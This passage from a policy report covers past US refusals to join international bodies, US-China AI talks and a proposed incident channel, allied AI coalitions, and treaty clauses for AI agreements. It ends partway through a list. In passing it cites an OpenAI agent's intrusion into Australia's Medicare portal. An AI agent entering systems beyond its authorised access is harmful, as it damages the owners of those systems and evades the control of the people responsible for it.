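The United States has also refused to join, or has left, several bodies whose main work was not weapons control. The dispute was over their power to judge, regulate or impose costs, which is closer to what the technical body in the training-run agreement would do. Other governments sometimes went ahead without the United States and sometimes rewrote the terms to win it over.

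### The League of Nations, 1919 and 1920

President Woodrow Wilson himself negotiated the Treaty of Versailles, which contained the charter of the League of Nations. League members promised to protect one another's territory and independence against outside attack. According to Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*, Wilson took no senators to Paris, although Republicans had just won the Senate, and Republicans argued that the League gave away too much American sovereignty.

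Teaching American History's *Wilson's Failure?* divides Wilson's opponents into "irreconcilables", who would have rejected any League, and "reservationists", who would accept it on conditions. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge proposed 14 such conditions. The most important, summarised in Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 261*, was that the United States took on no duty to defend another country by force or economic pressure. Another concerned votes, because Britain and its self-governing dominions had six seats in the League and the United States would have one. Voteview records that, until the numbers were equal, the United States would not agree to be bound unless Congress had consented beforehand.

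But most senators did not want complete freedom from the League. They voted 56 to 36 against a reservation that would have let the United States decide alone which questions affected its honour and interests, and keep those questions from the League's Council (Voteview).

Wilson said the reservations cut "the very heart out of the treaty", and after a stroke he sent Democratic senators messages telling them to oppose every reservation (Macmillan's *The Fight for the Treaty*). In November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty with the reservations by 55 votes to 39 and without them by 53 to 38, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. In March 1920 a version with reservations won 49 votes to 35, seven short of the required two thirds. Twenty-three Democrats voted against it, and the Senate would have approved the treaty if seven of them had ignored Wilson.

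The League's other members might well have accepted Lodge's terms. Viscount Grey, a former British foreign secretary just back from a mission to Washington, wrote to the Times in January 1920 that American membership with reservations was better than none. A majority of senators were willing to settle their sovereignty objection on those terms, but the United States refused membership entirely, largely because President Wilson, the League's chief supporter, would not compromise.

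The League operated without the United States until 1946. It settled some small disputes in the 1920s, but its members did not stop Japan in Manchuria or Italy in Ethiopia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* ranks the rejection as the fifth-worst decision in American foreign policy. That judgment assumes that an American government would have acted through the League in the 1930s. This is doubtful, because Congress passed laws for much of that decade to keep the country out of foreign wars.

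In July 1945, 25 years after rejecting the League of Nations, the Senate approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2. The American veto in the Security Council addressed most of Lodge's concerns. But the Second World War probably did more than the Charter's design to change the Senate's position, because the League's Council had also needed unanimity for most decisions.

### The Law of the Sea Convention

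The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets rules for navigation, fishing and coastal waters. It also created an International Seabed Authority to control mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. President Ronald Reagan refused to sign because of the mining rules. In a statement on 9 July 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982), he objected that they would deter mining, force companies to hand over technology and give the United States too small a role in decisions. He also said that amendments could take effect for the United States without its approval, which he called "clearly incompatible with the United States approach to such treaties".

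His complaint about amendments applies almost word for word to a technical body that can lower a training threshold. Under the 1982 text, a conference held after 15 years of commercial mining could eventually have changed the mining rules for every member once three quarters of them ratified the change.

Governments had adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, but Reagan pointed out that the countries voting no or abstaining produced more than 60% of the world's output. This made his position strong, because a seabed regulator would have had little to regulate without the countries that had the money and the mining companies.

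In 1994 the other governments rewrote the mining rules. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns*, which argues for joining the convention, says the United States would have a permanent seat on the Authority's Council and could block most substantive decisions, including budgets and new mining regulations. The agreement dropped compulsory technology transfer and cancelled the conference that could have imposed amendments.

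Britain and West Germany refused to sign the Convention in 1982, but Britain and the reunited Germany both joined within three years of its rewriting. President Clinton signed the new agreement in 1994 and sent it to the Senate with the Convention. He and the next two presidents, one of them a Republican, wanted the Senate to approve them. The Foreign Relations Committee endorsed the Convention in 2004 and 2007. By July 2012, however, 34 Republican senators had declared that they would vote against it, just enough to block it. The full Senate never voted, and the United States still has not joined.

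Some opponents say no redesign of the Law of the Sea Treaty could have worked. Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* quotes Reagan's diary for 29 June 1982, where he wrote that he would not sign "even without seabed mining provisions". The Republican senator Richard Lugar had argued the opposite, because Reagan asked for no changes outside the mining section. The public record supports Lugar. According to the American delegation's report, held by the Reagan Library, Reagan said in January 1982 that the other sections were acceptable, and he praised them ten days after the diary entry.

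The diary is better evidence of what Reagan privately wanted. Like India's papers on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it also shows negotiators that a government may have objections it hasn't published. But it doesn't explain what happened after 1994, when Reagan had long been out of office and the decision was up to senators.

A better explanation is that the United States lost very little by staying out. The Heritage Foundation's *Law of the Sea Treaty No Better Today Than During Reagan Years* notes that Reagan said the country would follow most of the Convention's provisions anyway, as customary law. He also claimed an exclusive economic zone of 200 nautical miles, which no foreign nation has challenged. A senator who distrusted the Authority could therefore vote no without giving up the rights the Navy and fishing fleets cared about. In April 2025 Trump went further and ordered officials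 to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law, which bypasses the Authority.

The Law of the Sea Convention is the best available test of whether concessions bring a reluctant state into a treaty, and the result is discouraging. The other governments met nearly every objection that Reagan had published, including the one about amendments. They convinced three US presidents and most of the other industrial countries, but not two thirds of the Senate. Part of the problem was the two-thirds rule itself, since 34 senators were enough to block the Convention in 2012. If the other 66 had all been in favour, they could have ended debate on an ordinary bill approving it, although the Republican House would probably have rejected the bill. The other governments had also made their concessions before the Senate committed itself to anything, so they had little left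 to offer.

### The Kyoto Protocol

The Senate objected to Kyoto much more because of fairness and cost than because of foreign authority. In 1995 the members of the UN climate convention agreed to negotiate new emission limits for rich countries while exempting developing countries from new commitments. On 25 July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, senators passed a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel against joining any such agreement. The vote was 95 to 0, with five senators not voting (U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997)).

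The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) set two conditions for an emissions agreement. Developing countries, including China and India, had to accept limits in the same period as rich ones, and the agreement could not seriously harm the American economy. Senators also argued on environmental grounds that exempting developing countries would undermine the whole effort, because they expected those countries' emissions to overtake those of rich countries as early as 2015. China alone passed the United States in about 2006, which supported their forecast.

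Unlike Wilson, who made the mistake of leaving senators at home, the Clinton administration had senators with it at Kyoto. Byrd (1998), in *Global Climate Change*, named six who had gone, including Hagel. American negotiators also got the system of tradable emission permits they wanted, but they agreed to cut US emissions to 7% below the 1990 level while developing countries accepted no limits. The administration signed the Protocol in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

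Conservative critics had worried about the signing of the Kyoto Protocol itself. In *Why the Kyoto Signing Signals Disregard For Congress*, the Heritage Foundation predicted that other countries would treat the signature as binding and that the United States would have to honour it, but neither Clinton nor Bush did. This offers some reassurance to anyone who fears that a president could commit the country to AI limits by signature alone.

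Kyoto took effect in 2005 without the United States. It weakened when Canada withdrew and Japan and Russia declined new targets after 2012. Many U.S. senators already wanted some domestic limits by 2005. According to *Kyoto Anniversary*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes such limits, a Senate resolution that year called for mandatory limits but kept the condition about economic harm.

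Governments then redesigned the regime almost completely. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, rich and poor countries alike submit targets of their own choosing and face no penalty under it for missing them. This largely met Byrd and Hagel's demand that developing countries act too. President Obama joined the agreement without a Senate vote. Trump left, Biden rejoined, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

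Trump called his first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement a reassertion of American sovereignty, although the United States had set its own emissions target and could change it. The agreement shows that a looser design can win over a president who already wants a deal. But that design did not stop the next president from withdrawing, and it was part of the reason withdrawal was easy.

The training-run agreement would meet the first of the Senate's 1997 conditions because it would also bind China. Senators could still apply the economic condition, and a falling threshold would make the cost hard to estimate in advance.

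### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It can try its members' nationals for these crimes wherever they are committed. It can also try anyone accused of committing them on a member's territory, so it could try an American soldier even though the United States never joined the court.

American diplomats won concessions when governments drafted the charter of the International Criminal Court in 1998. The court may take a case only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly, and the charter defines the crimes in detail. But the other governments would not exempt nationals of non-member states from the court's jurisdiction, and the United States voted against the text.

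Clinton nevertheless signed on 31 December 2000, the last possible day. Secretary of State Colin Powell later recalled that Clinton had not intended to ask the Senate to approve the treaty (USINFO (2002)). The Bush administration reversed the signature on 6 May 2002. In *International Criminal Court*, a letter to the UN Secretary-General, Bolton (2002) said that the United States did not intend to join and so had no legal obligations from having signed. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld called the court "unaccountable to the American people" and said it had no duty to respect Americans' constitutional rights (Garamone (2002), *U.S. Withdraws from International Criminal Court Treaty*). By then 66 countries had ratified the treaty, and the court opened that July without the United States (USINFO (2002)).

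Rumsfeld's argument is stronger than most sovereignty objections to AI bodies, because a criminal court can imprison people whose government never consented to it. The court's supporters reply that France can already try and imprison an American who commits a crime there, and may delegate that power to a court it has joined. This reply is convincing for ordinary soldiers and tourists, but less so for officials carrying out their government's policy, whom foreign courts have usually treated more cautiously.

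For some years the two sides lived with the disagreement, and American governments sometimes helped the court with cases against others. That changed after the court's judges allowed an investigation in Afghanistan that could cover American forces. Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor in 2020. Biden lifted them, but Trump began imposing sanctions again in 2025. In August 2026 the United States also sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). By October the United States had sanctioned more than a dozen judges and prosecutors (CBS News' *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026)).

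On 9 October the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. American companies and individuals have six months to end their business with it (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). Secretary of State Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," and told allies to join in. He blamed "globalist experts" who he said wanted more power "at the expense of our sovereignty" (Christenson, 2026, *Rubio slaps fresh sanctions on ‘rogue’ International Criminal Court*). Three of the court's judges are suing to overturn the sanctions on them (MLex, *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*).

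The court's 125 members met at the end of November to discuss how to delay or soften the measures, which take effect on 7 April 2027. The United States wants the court's powers to cover only members' nationals. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reported that diplomats expected no agreement on reforms, although several said privately that members could clarify whether the court may prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states. The court has survived 24 years of American refusal to join, but it is uncertain whether it can survive an active campaign against it.

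The dispute became this bitter because the court claims authority over people from countries that stayed out. An AI agreement would claim similar authority if it let its members punish laboratories in non-member countries, but not if it covered only its members' data centres. In the first case, Washington could respond with the same financial sanctions.

### The World Health Organization

Trump first tried to withdraw the United States from the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2020, but Biden cancelled the withdrawal. Trump started again on 20 January 2025, and the exit took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after the UN received notice (Euronews, 2026). CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) lists the government's three reasons: the WHO had mishandled Covid-19, had failed to reform, and could not show that it was independent of its members' political influence. Rubio and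 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. also said that the country was freeing itself from the organisation's "constraints" and would work on health directly with other countries (HHS, the US health department), although the three reasons did not include sovereignty.

Sovereignty was central to a separate decision six months earlier, when the United States rejected a set of amendments to the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries detect and report outbreaks. The WHO's members can amend these rules by a vote, and each amendment binds every country that does not reject it by a deadline. The 2025 Pandemic Agreement, in contrast, binds only countries that ratify it (South Centre, 2025). The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. In their statement, Kennedy and Rubio complained that the changes would have become binding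 even though the country was leaving the WHO, and said that "unelected global actors" should not dictate health policy (HHS).

HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) exaggerated what was at stake by claiming that the amended rules would let the WHO order global lockdowns. The rules give the WHO no such power, and governments may still ignore its emergency recommendations. The amendments did slightly increase the WHO's influence by creating a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which its head can declare.

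For AI, the opt-out procedure matters more than the dispute itself. The procedure worked as its designers intended. The United States and a few other countries rejected the amendments, which took effect for everyone else that September. American officials still described the procedure as a threat to sovereignty, because silence would have counted as consent. A right to refuse an organisation's decisions one at a time may do little to reassure a government that dislikes the organisation.

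The drafters of the Pandemic Agreement conceded even more by including a clause that denies the WHO any power to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccine mandates. Trump had already pulled American negotiators out of the talks, and they did not return despite the clause. WHO members adopted the agreement in May 2025 but are still negotiating an annex on sharing dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them, which they hope to finish by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

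In October 2026 the United States also voted against a UN declaration on pandemics, partly because it referred to agreements the country had not joined. Only Israel and Argentina voted with it, while 153 countries voted in favour (Cullinan, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*, 2026). Argentina was the only country to announce that it would follow the United States out of the WHO in early 2026 (Bloomberg, *WHO to Cut Jobs Amid ‘Significant’ Funding Constraints*, 2026).

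The WHO still operates, but with much less money. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the organisation's base budget for 2026 and 2027 fell by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and that it was losing nearly a quarter of its staff. Its emergency fund, which pays for the first response to an outbreak, held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million. According to the WHO, the remaining members had agreed in 2022 to raise their fees until they cover half of the core budget. That will make the organisation less dependent on any one donor, but not until around 2030.

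### The five cases compared

| | Power in dispute | What happened to the regime | What others offered | Did it win the United States over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | A duty to defend other members | Continued until 1946, but could not stop major aggression | Probably Lodge's reservations, which Wilson refused; later the UN Charter | Only in 1945, with a new body |
| Law of the Sea | Regulation of seabed mining | Continued after a redesign in 1994 | A Council seat, blocking power, no imposed amendments | Three presidents, but not the Senate |
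| Kyoto Protocol | Emission limits for rich countries only | Took effect in 2005, weakened, gave way to the Paris Agreement | Targets for all, which each country sets itself | Twice, and it left twice |
| International Criminal Court | Trials of non-members' nationals | Continued, now under threat from sanctions | Priority for national courts, precise definitions | No |
| World Health Organization | Health rules that bind unless a state objects | Continued with a fifth less money | An opt-out, and a clause ruling out lockdown powers | No |

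These five cases can't show how often concessions succeed, because they were chosen for US refusals. A list of treaties the Senate accepted with conditions, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, would make concessions look much more useful. Both lists would leave out treaties that nobody drafted because diplomats expected the United States to refuse. Concessions failed with the Law of the Sea, the court and the pandemic talks, but even if they worked half the time, three attempts in a row would all fail by chance one time in eight.

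Past refusals show that international bodies do not always collapse when the United States stays out, and that meeting a government's stated objections does not always persuade it to join. They can also suggest what to look for, such as whether a government loses anything by staying out and whether the people who must consent are the ones who made the objections. They can't isolate a cause, because presidents, Senate majorities and world events changed along with the treaty texts.

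These refusals are also a poor guide to whether an AI agreement could go ahead without the United States. The WHO's other members have patients to protect, and the seabed regulator's members have their own mining companies, so both groups have reasons to cooperate without the United States. But an agreement on AI training runs that left out either the United States or China would miss much of what it was meant to cover.

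## Bilateral and coalition arrangements the United States has accepted

While the Trump administration was rejecting global governance of AI, it was also making agreements about AI with other governments, including China's. This suggests that it did not object to cooperation itself. If it objected only to institutions, the agreements should not include anything resembling one.

### The proposal to China

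American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched, with Washington sending technical experts and Beijing sending political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

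Trump and Xi agreed to restart intergovernmental talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). This time trade negotiators did most of the coordinating because, according to an analysis from Fudan University, they already met often. The analysis predicted that the talks would lean towards trade matters such as export controls.

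On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. Beijing most wanted to reopen export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, but US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said these were excluded. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

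Using the trade talks put AI on the agenda of powerful officials who meet regularly. But a tariff dispute could interrupt talks about safety, and trade negotiators do not test models.

### Two descriptions of one agreement

The United States and China announced the agreement after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House said they had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and would set up a channel for "SI incidents" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" and a channel for "AI-related incidents" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

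The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese government did not use the term in its own text. The difference may be only a matter of pride, but it could cause trouble if the two sides disagreed about whether a fairly ordinary program was covered, because researchers use "super intelligence" more narrowly than "artificial intelligence". Neither government has published a definition of an incident that would settle the question.

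Stan reported that Kratsios supported the direct dialogue with America's main rival but repeated his warning about drift towards global governance.

In a fuller American account on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. The wire report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says the two countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human control as areas of work. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

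### What the November talks produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). This was a small change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any. Also on 19 November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to prevent AI security risks, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

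Bessent sounded more definite the next day, saying that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the decision to begin a large attack. Either would go beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But a person who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is also "involved", and neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

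It is unclear whether the dialogue session promised for November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have intended only the leaders' conversation. Neither government seems to have announced a separate working session, a shared testing method or a list of contacts for the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

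The talks have not eased the competition over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Xi met Trump anyway, which suggests that China finds the talks useful even when it gets nothing on export controls.

### When a government would send an alert

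EconoTimes reported that, as of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would trigger an alert, or what either side should do after receiving one. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in a 1971 agreement. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and to give advance notice of some missile launches. The agreement specified which events required notice, so officials did not have to decide during a crisis whether to send it.

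AI incidents are harder to describe in advance. OpenAI's agent did little damage in the Australian Medicare portal, but the same behaviour on a Chinese military network might look like the start of a war. A threshold based on damage would miss the second case until it was too late, while one that covered every intrusion could produce so many trivial alerts that serious ones were overlooked. The threshold could instead depend on the kind of system affected, so that any intrusion into a power grid or a military network required an alert, however little harm it did.

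The government receiving an alert also has to decide whether to believe it. A state that had attacked on purpose could call the attack an accident, so an apology alone proves little. A useful alert would include details the other side can check, such as which servers the agent used and when the company shut it down. Some of these details might expose how American companies test their models. EconoTimes quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings as suggesting that cooperation begin with non-sensitive technical information, but in an emergency the other government may need sensitive details to be convinced.

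Even with a good threshold, a government can pass on only what it knows, and a channel between governments would not have made OpenAI report the Medicare intrusion any sooner. A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

Some Chinese experts favor modest aims for cooperation with the United States. One scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrow projects, including exercises in which the two countries work through imagined AI incidents together or in parallel. Such exercises seem a good place to start because they would reveal disagreements about what an alert means before a real one arrives.

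### Pax Silica

The United States cooperates with its allies more on supplying AI than on limiting it. In December 2025, the United States and partners such as Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain met in Washington and started Pax Silica with a declaration on securing AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centres. Members promise to coordinate investment and depend less on suppliers that might cut them off, which in practice mostly means China.

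At the group's second summit, on 25 June 2026, Jacob Helberg presented the Declaration on AI Opportunity and argued for "innovation sovereignty". IANS reported that more than 20 countries supported the initiative, which promotes what American officials call a pro-innovation approach to regulation. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau used the summit to attack "the myth of AI global governance" at the UN and at China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

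A coalition that agrees to regulate lightly is still coordinating national policy. The governments that support the declaration accept an American view of how they should treat AI companies, which is the kind of influence over domestic rules that the United States objects to at the UN. However, they joined voluntarily, no staff will report on whether they comply, and a parliament can ignore the declaration without breaking a treaty. Some of these governments depend on American chips, though, and may find the declaration harder to ignore.

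### The network of testing institutes

The administration has also stayed in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the Biden administration helped to create. In December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

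The network's members work on how to measure what a model can do. Several institutes run the same tests on the same models and compare the results, because small differences in wording or settings can make a model look safer in one country than in another. In a 2025 exercise, they tested AI agents in several languages for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. Each government decides for itself what to do about a bad result.

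This work belongs on the common-standards step of the ladder of delegation, and it is technically more demanding than most of what the UN's scientific Panel does. Yet the United States stayed in the network and voted against appointing the Panel's members. Both bodies deal with the risks of advanced models, so the United States probably treated them differently because of their membership. The network's founders were almost all American allies, while the Panel includes Chinese and Russian experts and answers to a General Assembly in which the United States has one of 193 votes.

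### Biological and autonomous weapons

American positions on weapons do not always fit the pattern of working in small groups of friendly countries. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The convention has nearly 190 members, including China and Russia, and the United States had rejected an inspection protocol for it in 2001.

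The administration does not seem to have published a design for the system. A working group of the convention's members was already discussing verification. It had hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but carried its work over into 2026.

AI could help by searching scientific papers, purchase records and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme, but people would still have to inspect sites. Suppose a country has 10,000 legitimate laboratories and factories that could make germs, a number within Mahley's range for the United States. A system that wrongly flagged only 1% of them would raise 100 false alarms, and somebody would have to investigate each one. The members would then face the old question of whether to admit foreign inspectors. They would also have to trust whoever trained the system and chose its data, so China and the United States would be unlikely to accept each other's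 models.

The proposal is still evidence that the administration does not oppose all multilateral verification. So is the administration's attempt this autumn to arrange reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China. But the proposal is weaker evidence than a draft text would be, because a president can announce a verification system in a speech without accepting any inspection.

The United States took part in talks among many states on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, but tried to keep the result voluntary. Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement,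 and that Russia also resisted binding rules. The conference gave experts two years to write a text but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

This preference predates the Trump administration. In 2023 Biden's State Department launched a non-binding declaration on the military use of AI, which more than 50 countries endorsed but China did not. The American military wants to keep its options open while it develops these weapons, so the position in Geneva may reflect strategy as much as concern for sovereignty. That position also fits poorly with Bessent's announcement, one day earlier, that humans must always be involved. If the president did promise that to Xi, the United States would give up little by promising it to everyone, unless it wants to be free to reverse the commitment later.

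### What the United States has accepted and why

In most of these arrangements, the United States chose its partners, gave no secretariat power over itself, and can leave without much trouble. It could end the dialogue with China, for example, by not agreeing to another date.

The weapons talks show that the United States can accept an arrangement without choosing its partners. The Geneva conference is open to America's rivals, but it works by consensus, so the United States could have blocked a decision it disliked. In the General Assembly, it could not stop the appointment of the Panel's members. Washington seems to object most to bodies that can act despite its opposition. This fits its conduct better than a general dislike of cooperation does, but it is not a complete explanation, because the United States also refused to sign the 2025 Paris summit statement, which created no such body.

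None of these arrangements has yet required the United States to give up much, so they do not show that it would accept a demanding one. Telling China promptly about an American company's dangerous mistake would be the first real test.

Other governments can leave these arrangements easily too. China suspended several military dialogues with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. If either side can close an incident channel in anger, it may be shut when the danger of misunderstanding is greatest. A treaty would not force either government to answer a call, but closing the channel would then break a legal commitment and probably look worse to other governments.

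### States outside the arrangements

Countries outside these arrangements still benefit if Washington and Beijing avoid a war over a runaway program, but they benefit much less when an incident affects only them. Through the channel as announced, the United States would warn China about an American model, and China would warn the United States about a Chinese one. Australia would not have received an alert about Medicare through it, and Brazil would not receive one if a Chinese agent entered its tax system.

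Outsiders also have no say in the standards. If American and Chinese officials agree on how to test models before release, companies will probably build their products around those tests. Other governments would then receive models that had passed tests in English and Chinese, with no assurance that the safeguards worked in Swahili or Bengali. The testing network covers more languages, but its founding members included only one African country, Kenya, and none from Latin America.

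Governments left out of American coalitions can turn to China's new organisation, which is offering training and technology. Kenya has signed the agreement to create it and also belongs to the testing network, so countries do not always have to choose. But Pax Silica is built around trusted suppliers, and a country that buys its data centres from China may find it hard to join. For most developing countries, the UN remains the only place to discuss the risks of AI with both powers without an invitation from either.

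## Designs for AI agreements that leave authority with states

The United States could accept Pax Silica, the testing network and the dialogue with China partly because they require little of it. A more demanding agreement could also leave most decisions with governments if its drafters planned for that. For decades, lawyers have used clauses for this purpose, and engineers are now working out how inspectors could check a data centre without learning confidential information.

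### Clauses that keep decisions at home

Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argued in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that states shape agreements to fit the problem they face. They expected states to give a central body more work when they can't see what other states are doing, and to want flexible terms and more control over decisions when they don't know how events will turn out. Both conditions hold for AI, so the theory suggests shared monitoring and national control over the rules. But it predicts what governments will find useful, which may not be enough to keep people safe.

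The most common tool is national implementation. The treaty specifies a result, such as the declaration of large training runs, and each government achieves it through its own laws. An American laboratory would then deal only with American officials. The other parties would have to trust those officials or find a way to check their work.

A *reservation* is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change a term for itself. Other members can usually apply the same exception to that state, so if the United States excluded its military data centres from inspection, China could refuse to show its own to the Americans. Many treaties forbid reservations or allow only a few, because a treaty with many exceptions commits its members to little.

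The strength of a security exemption depends largely on who decides when it applies. The main treaty on trade in goods seems to leave that decision to governments, letting each take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. In 2019, however, a World Trade Organization panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that it could check whether an emergency existed. The drafters of an AI agreement could allow or exclude such review, and a government with secret military projects would want it excluded.

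Arms control treaties usually let a state leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The notice period is 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention and a year in the Outer Space Treaty. An expiry date goes further, because the agreement ends unless governments renew it. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years.

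Expiry dates suit AI agreements especially well because limits on computation go out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could do with about 4 × 10²³ operations what once took 10²⁵. A three-year agreement would force governments to review the threshold before it became meaningless, and national legislatures could vote on the new one.

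The alternative is to let a technical body change the threshold but limit its power. Governments could require their consent to changes or allow opt-outs. They could also fix a floor at ratification, so that the body could lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ but no further. Legislators would then know before voting how strict the threshold could become. At the estimated rate of progress, though, that tenfold margin would be enough for only about two years.

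### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI contains nearly all of these clauses. The Council adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it to countries outside Europe, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported. Parties must ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

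Each party may either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or address the risks through other measures. This was a compromise with governments, including the American one, that wanted to exclude companies from the convention. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page kept by the Dutch government, records that Norway declared it would apply the duties to companies, that the EU will do so through its AI Act, and that Ukraine chose other measures.

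The convention's exemptions are wide. No party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security, and national defence is excluded. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also excluded, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. Most training runs would therefore fall outside the convention, since developers train models before releasing them. Each party sets up its own oversight and reports to a conference of the parties. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, and a party can leave on about three months' notice. However, the convention allows only one reservation, for federal states whose central government shares power with provinces.

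The convention is not in force, although some websites describe it as if it were. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later, according to another notice from the Council of Europe (2026). In late October, the Treaty Database still listed only the EU's ratification. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council, the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

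Two years is not long for a treaty, and some governments may be waiting to pass national laws first. But the convention's generous exemptions, which helped to attract an American signature, also left governments with little reason to hurry.

### Certifying regulators instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a stronger arrangement that still keeps foreign officials out of companies. An international organisation would certify countries, much as one now does for aviation safety. It would work in five steps:

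1. The organisation writes minimum standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. Each government puts the standards into its own law. One version would require licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
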